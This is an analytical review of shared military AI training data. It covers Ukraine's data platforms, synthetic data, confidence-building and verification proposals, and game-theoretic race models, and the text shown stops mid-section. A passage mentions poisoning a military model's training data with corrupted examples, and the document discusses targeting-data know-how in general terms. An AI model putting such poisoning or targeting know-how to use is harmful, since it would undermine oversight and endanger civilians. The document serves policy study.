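# Shared Military Training Data and Joint AI Development: Effects on Arms Races and Stability

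## Military training data, how states share it, and what stability means

Military training data are the examples, such as labelled drone images or sonar recordings, from which a military artificial intelligence (AI) model learns its task. Armed forces have mostly kept such data to themselves. In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies who want to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), and several partners have since signed up.

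Nobody has yet directly tested how this kind of sharing affects relations between states, so any answer has to draw on expert argument, formal models, the record of older exchanges, technical experiments and current programmes. Sharing might build trust among participants and perhaps, in some forms, between rivals. It might also speed up competition in weapons or make military AI harder for outsiders to judge.

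### One model and the data behind it

To build a model that recognises vehicles in drone video, developers cut the footage into still frames, and people draw a box around every vehicle and name it, for example "tank" or "truck". The box and the name together are the label. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. In training, software runs a frame through the network, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next output closer to the label. After many rounds, the developers test the model on frames they held back from training. Without labels, the software would have nothing to compare the output with. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adds that a model left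 to work out what data means by itself may get it wrong.

The Pentagon built a model of this sort in 2017 through Project Maven, so that analysts would not have to count cars and people in drone footage from the war against ISIS. Allen (2017) reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images one at a time for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to reach a million within weeks. The model needs many images because the same truck looks different from another altitude or angle, at a lower resolution, or in a crowded street. Maven as a whole cost about $70 million. Labelling alone can now cost far more. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) set a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years for one labelling contract, which supports Maven and other programmes.

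The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a detection system trained on 5 million annotated battlefield frames. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's figures, detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. That figure is hard to interpret because the ministry gives no false alarm rate, and a model could detect most targets while also flagging many civilian vehicles.

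Drones record enormous amounts of video, but Deng argues that labelled and varied data is scarce. In one survey that Deng cites, only 13 per cent of active-duty US personnel thought their agency had the systems to label data effectively. Much material never reaches a labeller. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) quotes a Navy technology chief who says the service captures "minuscule percentages" of it.

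The data also has to fit the task. A drone that flies high collects steep downward views, which are of little use to a drone that flies low. Deng describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which a classifier trained on pictures taken on the ground did badly on images from directly overhead and improved as the camera moved away and the angle flattened. The images must also show the right objects. According to CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, a company that wants to intercept Shahed attack drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds, and pictures of tanks will not help it. Civilian data seldom fills the gap. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of research on national data advantages, gives the example of traffic data from self-driving cars, which would not help a self-driving tank on shell-pocked ground. Steckler and Winter-Levy note that battlefield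 data also loses value as the character of a conflict changes, so a state that stops collecting it will end up with an outdated library.

Secrecy makes the data shortage worse. Drone footage can reveal how sharp the camera is, where the aircraft flew and what its operators were looking for, as well as the weaknesses of any model trained on it. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, warn that a system may respond unpredictably to a situation missing from its training data. An enemy who knows what is missing can use those gaps to hide. States also have a commercial motive for secrecy, because a country that has handed over its data has less to bargain with. Deng finds that even allies do not easily share sensitive military data.

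### Synthetic data

One response to the shortage is synthetic data, which a simulation or an AI model generates to reproduce properties of real data. For example, a developer can place a digital tank in a digital forest and render it from every angle, in snow, smoke or low sun. The software can label each image automatically because it already stores the tank's position. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024) recommends synthetic data for recognising combat vehicles because real labelled data is hard to find and create. Other methods train a generative model on real pictures so that it can produce new ones with the same statistical patterns.

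Mantellassi's 2024 UNIDIR seminar report, *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, distinguishes three forms of synthetic data. A fully synthetic dataset contains no real records. A partially synthetic one keeps real records but replaces chosen sensitive features with invented values. With drone video, that might mean leaving the tank as filmed and replacing the landscape behind it. A hybrid dataset combines real records with fully synthetic ones. The choice matters to a state worried about secrets because whoever receives a partially synthetic or hybrid dataset still holds some real material.

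The main technical worry is the reality gap, the small differences between simulated and real scenes. Deng explains that sophisticated models often learn to exploit these differences. A vehicle detector may learn quirks of the graphics software instead of features of tanks, and so do well in the laboratory but badly in the field.

### Ways of sharing

A state can share quite different things. The most generous option is to copy the raw data. The partner then gets the video files with all their metadata, such as times, coordinates and sensor settings. The owner cannot take the files back, and the partner can label them for any purpose, keep them indefinitely and pass them on.

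Before sharing cleaned data, the owner or a contractor removes sensitive details and faulty frames, and usually adds labels. The nearest public example comes from a company. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that the US firm Enabled Intelligence, which also won the $708 million labelling contract, now offers labelled drone footage from Ukraine to approved users in Ukraine, the United States and the other NATO countries. The quality claims are the company's own, and its chief executive would not say where the footage came from. Cleaned data discloses less than raw data but may be worth more to the partner, because the expensive preparation is already done.

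A state can also share synthetic data that imitates the original files instead of sharing the files themselves. For this reason, Mantellassi's report raises the idea of synthetic data as a "neutral ground" for joint projects, although it can still leak traces of the original data.

On a closed platform, the partner brings a model to the owner's secure system, trains it there and leaves with the trained model, without ever receiving the dataset. Ukraine's Avengers Labs works this way. Partners train models "without direct access to the dataset itself", according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). It announced Denmark's entry in November, three months after the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* announced Britain's. The owner can watch what partners do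 and end their access, but it cannot easily take back what a partner's model has already learned.

A state can also supply a finished model without sharing the training data or how it trained the model. The partner gains a working capability at once but has little means of finding out what examples the model was trained on or where it will fail. This is a practical problem because, as Persi Paoli and colleagues point out, a system that passes its tests in a desert may not do as well in snow. They still expect security partners to share many models and much training data.

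Joint development does not fit neatly on this scale, because states that build, train or test a system together may use any of the arrangements above. The Danish agreement gives Denmark access to the platform, and the two ministers also signed a letter of intent to develop AI systems together, with a bilateral working group to coordinate. People who build something together learn more about each other's methods, delays and failures than they could from any transfer of files.

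### Informing data and enabling data

Most of what follows depends on distinguishing two kinds of data that a state might send to a rival. Informing data, such as a list of the sender's tanks by type and base, reveals information about the sender's forces. Enabling data, such as several hundred thousand labelled pictures of tanks, can help the recipient improve its own forces.

Under classic arms control, states exchanged informing data. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, members gave one another yearly figures on the numbers and locations of their tanks, artillery and aircraft. Such figures can calm a rival because they replace a worst-case guess with a number that inspectors can check. They also contain little that anyone could build into a weapon.

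Training data is mostly enabling, and officials describe it that way. In *Pentagon's AI chief says data labeling is key* (Demarest, 2023), the Pentagon's AI chief describes labelling, such as sorting pictures into "tank" and "not tank", as a way to win a race with China. Officials never described troop counts that way, so even if exchanging them steadied the Cold War, that is weak evidence that exchanging target images would have a similar effect today. A state that sends such images to a rival improves the rival's weapons, even if it sends them in goodwill.

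The boundary blurs in places. A set of drone images enables the recipient, but it also shows what the sender's cameras can see and which targets the sender cares about. Pictures of a state's own vehicles would inform a rival and also help it target them. A state could instead describe a dataset without releasing it, by listing the vehicle types, weather, viewing angles and test results. A rival would learn something about how reliable the resulting model is but would gain much less for its own. Civilian developers already have a standard format for such descriptions, Croissant, which Mantellassi mentions in discussing standards. A description would still need checking, and it could point an enemy to gaps in the data.

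### Arms races, stability and trust

An *arms race* is a build-up in which rivals add forces or technology faster because each responds to the other. Britain and Germany had one before 1914. In 1909, alarmed by German shipbuilding, Britain ordered eight battleships in a single programme. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called concerns about an AI arms race overblown because spending was modest and armies seemed to be adopting AI much as they had adopted computers. That judgement predates the mass use of AI-assisted drones in Ukraine, and by 2025 Persi Paoli and colleagues were listing a potential AI arms race among the security risks. Even so, a good test for an arms race is still whether states are responding to their rivals, not just whether their budgets are growing.

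*Arms race stability* means that neither rival has a strong reason to build up its arms faster. The United States and the Soviet Union sought it in 1972 by signing a treaty that limited missile defences. A side that expected its missiles to get through had less reason to build more of them.

*Crisis stability* holds when neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first. It concerns days or hours, whereas arms race stability concerns years. A model like the vehicle detector could weaken crisis stability if it reliably found mobile missile launchers, because their owner might fear losing them and fire early.

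Both arise from the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. A country may train its detector to stop an invading column, but the same detector would serve an attacker just as well, and a neighbour cannot tell from the software which use is intended. In a version of the dilemma that CNAS describes, each side cuts its testing short because it fears the other will deploy first. This leads to a "race to the bottom" on safety even if neither side buys more weapons.

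A *confidence-building measure* is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a state's military conduct more predictable to others. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres by warships. CNAS sorts such measures into four kinds: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, setting rules of the road, and limiting readiness or operations. An exchange of training data would fall under the first kind, but the historical examples of that kind involve data shared to inform other states rather than to train AI.

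*Transparency*, finally, means how much outsiders, especially rivals, can learn about a state's military AI and its limits. Rivals can count tanks in satellite images, but they cannot learn a vehicle detector's error rate that way. CNAS expects the shift from hardware to software to make relative strength harder to judge, though it allows that AI tools for intelligence analysis could make it easier. Sharing can also make military AI more transparent to some states and less so to others. Denmark now knows more about Ukrainian AI, and Russia may find it harder to work out what Danish drones can recognise.

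### Four cases and the evidence for each

Ukraine's defence minister, Evgeniy Khmara, said the Danish agreement had potential for "cooperation that will make both sides stronger". By "both sides" he meant the two partners, and he may well be right. But the same prospect gives Russia a reason to respond. A good deal of confusion comes from assuming that an effect on one group determines the effect on another, so it helps to separate four cases.

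Sharing among allies affects the trust between them, the costs they share and their dependence on one another. It also affects how threatened their rivals feel and what those rivals build in response. Sharing between rivals is the closest to traditional arms control and has the fewest examples in AI. In open release, an owner publishes data for anyone to download. Mantellassi notes that wider access to synthetic data could narrow the digital divide but could also make military AI easier to develop, and asks whether export controls should cover some synthetic datasets.

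| Case | Would suggest more trust or stability | Would suggest faster competition or less openness |
|---|---|---|
| Allied sharing: effect on the allies | Partners go on sharing through political disputes and report failures to one another | An owner cuts off access to extract concessions; partners' systems make the same mistakes on the same inputs |
| Allied sharing: effect on rivals | Rivals' procurement stays on its earlier course; rivals agree to talks or limits | Rivals order more drones, decoys or jammers in reply, form data pacts of their own, or classify more |
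| Sharing between rivals | Exchanges survive a crisis; dangerous incidents become rarer; each side holds back systems it could field | Shared data turns up in new weapons; one side supplies false data or breaks off the exchange |
| Open release | Outsiders find and publish defects; states adopt common tests | Armed groups or additional states field systems built on the data |

Of these signs, announcements and ministers' speeches are weak evidence, since every government calls its own agreements stabilising. Procurement is stronger evidence because it costs money, but it has to be compared with an estimate of what the rival would have bought anyway. That estimate is very hard to make in the Ukrainian case. Russia is at war and would be buying drones whether or not Denmark trained a model in Kyiv's system, so a rise in Russian orders after November 2026 would not by itself show that Russia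 was responding to the sharing. Orders for a specific countermeasure, or an official document that names the sharing as the reason, would be much better evidence.

Looking only at whether fighting broke out can also make confidence-building measures seem to have failed when they limited the harm. India and China had such measures along their disputed border, and these did not prevent the clashes of 2020. But CNAS judges that they probably kept the death toll down, because both sides generally did not use their firearms, in line with earlier agreements.

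Secrecy is the most difficult sign to work with because it is both an effect worth measuring and an obstacle to measuring the others. If a state responds to its rivals' data-sharing with a classified programme, it will appear, for at least some years, to have shown restraint.

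## What experts and international bodies have argued

### Synthetic data as neutral ground

The fullest argument that shared data could make relations between states more stable came from a half-day online event UNIDIR held on 29 October 2024. Six speakers from universities, research institutes and industry discussed how to govern synthetic data, and Mantellassi wrote up the discussion.

Mantellassi explains that armed forces often want to pool their data, but classification makes this difficult. If a synthetic dataset left out the secret details, several states could train and test a system on this "neutral ground" without exchanging any real footage. They could also build collective datasets and use them to make their systems work together. Because the field is so young, they could agree early on common norms for generating and using synthetic data. Mantellassi suggests a multilateral taskforce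 on data governance, which could work out procedures and accountability standards.

Mantellassi concludes that such collaboration could contribute to "a more stable and secure international environment", but he gives no mechanism that would reassure rivals. The benefits he names are greater cohesion among allied forces and more effective joint operations. If Polish and German drones learned to recognise the same Russian vehicles and could pass targets to one another, Russian planners would face a more capable opponent.

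A defender of the conclusion could argue that systems trained on more varied scenes might make fewer mistakes near a rival's forces and so cause fewer dangerous incidents. That is plausible, but the same training makes the systems better at finding targets, and a rival will probably worry about that first. The allies could instead invite the rival to test its own systems on the shared dataset, so that each side learns roughly where the other's systems fail, but the rival would have good reasons to decline or to do badly on purpose.

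The proposed norms look more promising. Rivals could agree on how to label synthetic data, for example, without sharing any images. But any gain in stability would then come from the negotiations rather than from sharing data.

The proposal also assumes that the shared dataset holds nothing sensitive, although synthetic data can leak traces of the original, as Mantellassi acknowledges.

### Proliferation and lost traceability

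Mantellassi also warns of proliferation once synthetic data has spread. A state that has never flown drones over a battlefield has no footage of burning tanks or camouflaged artillery, which limits what it can build. With a good synthetic dataset, it could train a target detector anyway.

One reply is that the gap between states with and without AI is itself dangerous. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) of the NPSGlobal Foundation points out that most states will buy or license military AI from a small group of countries and companies. A buyer that cannot examine a system may also be "importing dependency", because the supplier may control the updates, the cloud servers and access to the data. Argüello wants states to learn to evaluate and supervise AI systems before they get help obtaining sensitive capabilities.

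Her ordering would probably prevent some accidents and some bad contracts, but it does not address the worry about proliferation, because a state that has learned to audit a target detector still has the detector.

Errors in a military AI system can be hard to trace when several parties supply its training data. Suppose one state films military vehicles, a contractor turns the footage into synthetic images, a second state adds its own pictures, and a company trains the model. If the finished system mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, investigators have to work out whose data caused the error. Mantellassi notes that synthetic data adds more people to this chain, some of them outside the armed forces, and that poor records of where data came from make it harder to audit a dataset for bias. Persi Paoli and colleagues say that states need traceable systems, or at least sound documentation,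 to meet their duty under the laws of war to investigate alleged violations.

*Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by two UNIDIR researchers for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the kind of fault that can go unnoticed in a dataset. In 2020 the research group AlgorithmWatch showed that a Google image-recognition service labelled a handheld thermometer a "gun" when the hand holding it was dark-skinned and an "electronic device" when the hand was light-skinned. A military that received a dataset with a similar flaw would need to know who had collected the images, why, and how they had been processed since. The paper lists these questions and others, including who has sold the data and which country's laws apply to it. It leaves the question of who is responsible once several states have shared or merged their data to future research.

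Mantellassi reports that some supporters of synthetic data, mainly discussing civilian uses, think it could improve records by allowing open data catalogues and audit trails. This makes sense technically, because software that generates an image can also log every setting it used. But partners would need to keep their logs in a common format, and when Mantellassi wrote there was no international standard for generating synthetic data. Lost traceability still looks like the easier of the two problems to fix, because partners can agree to keep better records but cannot easily recall a dataset that has spread.

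### Data as a reward for accepting monitoring

A year before the UNIDIR event, OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, published the results of a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) includes dataset sharing among the measures that participants proposed, along with crisis hotlines and incident reporting.

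The datasets they describe consist mainly of questions that a model should refuse to answer. For instance, one laboratory might collect questions about making a nerve agent and share them with others, so that they could check whether their own models refused. Small laboratories would benefit most, since they cannot afford large teams of outside experts to probe their models. US rules restrict the export of some weapons-related information, which limits even this kind of sharing. Many laboratories avoid the problem by testing their models only with information that the rules do not cover.

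Shoker and colleagues have good reason to think that competitors could share such material, because research on making models safer is largely separate from research on making them more capable. A laboratory can therefore share its work on refusals without losing its lead. Safety and capability are harder to separate in target recognition, where the images used to train a drone to spare ambulances also train it to find troop carriers. The workshop's case for sharing datasets therefore does not apply to most of the data that armed forces want.

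A second idea from the workshop is closer to an arms-control bargain. Participants suggested that states which accept monitoring and verification could gain access to pools of data. These states would first get access to facilities for testing and evaluating AI, then to data and to subsidies that help young companies test their systems. Staging the rewards would let the organisers withhold the next one from a state that stopped cooperating.

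Shared data would be an incentive only for states that want it. Shoker and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for countries that are already rich in data, and name the United States and China. They also expect some weaker states to suspect that confidence-building measures would put them at a disadvantage, and to consider shared data too little compensation. A data pool might therefore bring some middle-sized states under monitoring without changing the main rivalry.

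Pooling test facilities and refusal data would do little to improve anyone's weapons, but a pool of target images would give a state better targeting in return for accepting inspectors. Trading knowledge for restraint can make sense if the restraint is worth more than the knowledge, but the workshop did not work out the terms or settle who would run the scheme. Two groups of participants independently compared the body they had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an analogy that the proceedings describe as "potentially problematic".

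### Telling rivals more without giving them data

Other experts would start by sharing information about military AI, but not the training data. CNAS suggested in 2021 that states could publish how they test and evaluate their military AI without revealing what any particular system can do. The United States already takes a similar approach to new weapons. It encourages other countries to carry out strict legal reviews but does not release its own.

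CNAS itself raises the main objection, which is that if the measure succeeds, rivals will learn to test their systems better and then field more effective ones. It replies that a state can describe its procedures in general terms and withhold the technical detail. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, and CNAS leaves open whether an adversary's effective AI or its unsafe AI is the greater danger. The answer probably depends on the system. An autonomous patrol boat that misreads a warning manoeuvre could draw both sides into a crisis, so each side has an interest in the other's boat working properly, but neither has a comparable interest in the other's artillery becoming more accurate. The objection is stronger for enabling data such as target images.

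CNAS also suggests rules for how autonomous vehicles should behave when they meet another country's forces, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States could check compliance by observing whether a drone keeps its distance, without access to its software or the data behind it. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement. Such agreements have a mixed record, though. Washington and Beijing signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their forces continued. CNAS presented all its measures as preliminary ideas for discussion and did not specifically advocate any of them.

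Persi Paoli and colleagues proposed a similar list of measures in 2025, none of which requires states to share training sets. States could exchange information voluntarily, set up joint groups of technical experts, and report accidents and near misses. They could also announce certain AI-enabled exercises in advance, much as European states announce large troop exercises under the Vienna Document.

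The case for greater openness rests partly on the harm secrecy does. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, argues that when states hide what their military AI can do, others grow suspicious and may feel compelled to develop their own capabilities in secret. This familiar account of how arms races begin fits the security dilemma well, but Marijan offers it as a general expectation and does not trace it through a particular case in military AI.

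She also warns that too much detail about how a system works could show an attacker how to interfere with it, or how to poison its data by slipping corrupted examples into the training set. She thinks states are unlikely to open their systems to adversaries, and that outside inspectors are unlikely to certify them soon. She finds it unclear how much states are willing to disclose even to allies. She hopes for "translucency" in the uses that matter most to global security, combined with binding legal limits.

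Marijan does not say how much a state would have to reveal to make its rivals less suspicious, and this is hard to determine. She also cites research on how powerful states promote transparency for their own strategic purposes. A rival that knows this may see an offer of openness as another attempt to gain an advantage.

### Cooperation without trust, and data for inspectors

Argüello assumes that rivals will not trust one another. In her view, nuclear cooperation often worked because each side recognised that an accident or miscalculation could hurt it too. Military AI creates a similar shared interest. If two states cannot communicate about a malfunction, one may mistake the other's accident for an attack. She therefore proposes points of contact, procedures for reporting serious incidents, and agreed criteria for suspending a system that malfunctions. She accepts that AI differs greatly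 from nuclear technology, especially in how fast it spreads and how hard it is to verify. She wants to borrow working practices from the nuclear field without copying its treaties.

She mostly proposes ways to guard data. States should keep an inventory of their sensitive datasets, control who can change them, and delete them securely when a system is retired. She writes that cooperation can begin with "non-sensitive practices" such as joint simulations of an incident, and move to more sensitive areas later. Training data would therefore come late, if at all. The CIGI paper similarly recommends neutral platforms, for example within the UN, where states could build trust by exchanging lessons about managing data, such as what to require of suppliers. It does not recommend exchanging the datasets themselves.

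Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, do see a role for training data between rivals. The two researchers work at a US national laboratory and presented the paper at a leading machine-learning conference. They want states to agree on which parts of a military AI system to open to inspection. Their candidates include the training data, the model's code, its logs and its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The agreements would have to protect confidential material, so an inspector might examine a dataset without taking a copy. If this worked, enabling data would serve the purpose of informing data, because the rival would learn something about the system without gaining the means to build one.

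Fujimoto and Benz explain why AI researchers would have to help invent the verification methods. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They used a detector that picked up the warheads' different neutron signatures. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers can partly reconstruct how a neural network reaches its outputs, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

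Fujimoto and Benz then present arguments against their own position. A state that opens its systems to inspection may expose weaknesses that an enemy can exploit. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, because its members have never agreed on a formal system of verification. Biological research, like AI research, takes place in companies as well as governments, has spread across the world, and has mostly peaceful uses. Software is even harder to inspect because it is intangible and changes quickly. The political climate has also worsened, and New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

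Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, that all sides will have to compromise, and that if arms control is too risky for now, states should proceed cautiously and keep talking. This is a fair argument for doing the research, but however urgent the risks are, a state has little reason to show a rival its training data until an inspection method works. They also suggest monitoring the computing power that states use for military AI, which would be easier to measure, but they have not yet tested whether it tracks the dangers they care about.

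### Where governments have got to

Governments have said less about data than experts have. The clearest joint statement is in the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 54 states had endorsed by January 2025, according to Marijan. Under the declaration, states should build military AI with data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The provision does not cover showing the data to other countries. Canada and Portugal lead a working group on accountability and transparency under the declaration, and Marijan suggests that the group could share its recommendations with less like-minded states outside it.

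The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have a wider membership that includes China. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. More than 50 states endorsed a call to action after the first summit. Marijan values the summits because states can talk there without pressure to accept specific rules. Progress on data has been slow, however. Mantellassi reported in late 2024 that experts had identified data as a priority for responsible military AI but that governance discussions remained general. Some regional talks had taken place, especially in regions where a lack of data keeps states from building military AI and synthetic data might therefore be most welcome.

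United Nations talks on military AI long concentrated on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly broadened the subject with resolution 79/239, which covers military AI beyond weapons and invited states and organisations to submit their views. The report by Persi Paoli and colleagues was UNIDIR's contribution. A later resolution, 80/58, affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage from early design to retirement. According to Argüello, it also calls for narrowing the divide between states with AI and those without, and links this to international cooperation and capacity-building. Poorer states could cite that language when asking for access to data, but equally when asking for training courses or legal advice.

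By June 2026 the process had reached informal exchanges in Geneva, where Argüello spoke. She said there was growing recognition that cooperation had to move beyond dialogue and produce practical tools, which suggests it had not yet done so. She also called the law fragmented, with autonomous weapons still under discussion in a separate forum.

Among UN-process proposals, the one from Persi Paoli and colleagues comes closest to joint development. They suggest that states use regional organisations to set up joint AI projects and align their technical and legal requirements. This differs from an alliance scheme because some regional bodies include rivals. The ASEAN Regional Forum, which they give as an example, brings together states with competing claims in the South China Sea, and a joint project there could in principle build confidence between them. But CNAS notes that ASEAN works by consensus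 and struggles to turn dialogue into policy on contested issues, and a project on target recognition would be among the most contested.

### How much weight expert judgement can carry

People who have worked on arms control or built AI systems are well placed to identify obstacles to an agreement and missing steps in an argument. They can explain, for example, that classification stops armies from pooling footage, or that inspectors cannot yet read a neural network the way earlier inspectors read a neutron detector. They are much less able to predict how strongly a rival would react to a data pact, because that depends on the rival's fears and budgets, and there are almost no past exchanges of training data between rivals to learn from.

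There are also fewer independent opinions than publications. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR spoke at the 2024 event, co-wrote the CIGI paper on data and helped write the 2025 report with Persi Paoli, who had commented on a draft of Mantellassi's summary. Michael Horowitz co-wrote the CNAS report, and Marijan, Shoker and colleagues, and Fujimoto and Benz all cite his work on confidence-building. When these writers agree, they may partly be repeating one another.

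Some of the people and organizations making these arguments also have a stake in the outcome. The founder of Syntheticus, a synthetic-data company, was one of the six speakers at the UNIDIR event and commented on the draft. OpenAI helped to run a workshop whose recommendations give AI companies a large role in diplomacy. Points that run against a speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight, such as workshop participants' doubt that shared data would appeal to the United States or China. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, and Shoker and colleagues were frank about the limits of their own proposals.

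## Formal models of sharing between competitors

Many of the experts who want rivals to share more information about military AI assume that doing so reduces suspicion. Game theorists have examined that assumption with mathematical models. They specify what each competitor wants, knows and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would gain by changing alone. These models can show which facts determine whether the assumption holds, though they cannot predict what Moscow or Washington will do. Two of those facts, how far apart the competitors are in the race and how much a small lead is worth, seldom come up in the expert debate.

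In most of these models the danger is a "disaster", an accident that harms everyone because somebody hurried.

### How knowing more about a rival can add danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

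The danger then depends on what the teams know. For two bitter enemies (e = 1) with a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's. With a maximum of 4, capability matters more than cutting corners, and these two risks fall to 8 and 23 per cent respectively.

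Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge because it leads likely winners to cut precautions. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which is uncommon. When capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts precautions if it sees a rival close behind, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

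The result can reverse at lower enmity. With e = 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent under public knowledge and 78 per cent under private knowledge. Openness therefore does not always increase the risk in this model, although people often cite the model as a warning against openness.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technologies and merging into joint projects. However, their equations do not include sharing and treat enmity as a fixed number, so the model cannot show whether exchanging discoveries would make two hostile states less hostile. Merging has a clearer effect because it leaves fewer competitors, which reduces the danger in most of their cases. By the same logic, a data-sharing deal that equips a new entrant could increase the danger.

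### Decisiveness and the technology gap

The highest score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add it. Two states compete to field a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s, and its performance in the race is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

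P1 = e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2)).

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side is equally likely to win regardless of performance. As m grows very large, even the smallest lead decides the race, and the model approaches the one above.

State 1's expected payoff is

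s1·P1 + (1 − η)·s2·P2,

where η is enmity. In words, a state gains 1 if it wins and its technology works, a smaller amount if its rival wins safely, and nothing if there is a disaster. Cutting safety raises the chance of winning but lowers the value of a win.

This example uses invented numbers to show how decisiveness and the gap together affect the outcome. If both states start with the same level of safety and one gives up 0.1 of it, that state's chance of winning changes as follows.

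| Position before the cut | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival | 50% to 55% | 50% to 73% |
| 0.5 behind | 27% to 31% | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| 0.5 ahead | 73% to 77% | 99.3% to 99.8% |

When m = 2, the cut gains the state about four or five percentage points, whatever its position in the race. When m = 10, it gains the state 23 points if the race is even and almost nothing if one side is far ahead.

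Suppose enmity is 0.9 and both states start fully safe. In a level race at m = 10, the cut in safety raises a state's expected payoff from 0.55 to about 0.69, so it will cut. At m = 2, the same cut lowers the payoff slightly, to 0.54, so it will not. A leader 0.5 ahead at m = 10 would reduce its payoff from 0.99 to 0.90 by cutting, so it has a strong incentive to stay safe. The laggard in that race gains a little by cutting, but it hardly ever wins, so its cut adds little to the overall risk. Sharing that closes a gap can therefore increase the incentive to cut safety, and the increase may be largest for the leader.

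Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of m = 6. Public knowledge leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart in capability, but to cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part in who wins, so even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, and the reduction in competition is the stronger effect.

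Nobody has measured m for a real military technology, so the figure of six cannot be applied directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and Britain and the United States could predict much better what more effort would achieve. American spending rose sharply, and the early caution faded.

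Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss historical cases in which knowledge of a rival's capabilities mattered. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about Soviet production. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly showed Washington that a close rival had got ahead, and Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had treated as a low priority. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because the United States sped up both times and the lessons differ only if one accepts Emery-Xu and colleagues' interpretation of how large each gap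 seemed.

The paper also discusses "safety sharing", which refers to races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, so that both sides' precautions count, rather than to giving a rival safety knowledge. Each state then puts less effort into safety, because its precautions slow only its own progress but partly protect its rival. Military AI probably resembles this case more than a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since both sides field systems regardless of who is ahead.

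### Giving a rival safety knowledge

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) comes closer to addressing whether to help a rival make its weapons safer. In the model, two states decide in each period whether to wait, deploy a cautious version of a technology, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. A state that waits may learn how to make the technology safe, but its rival may win in the meantime.

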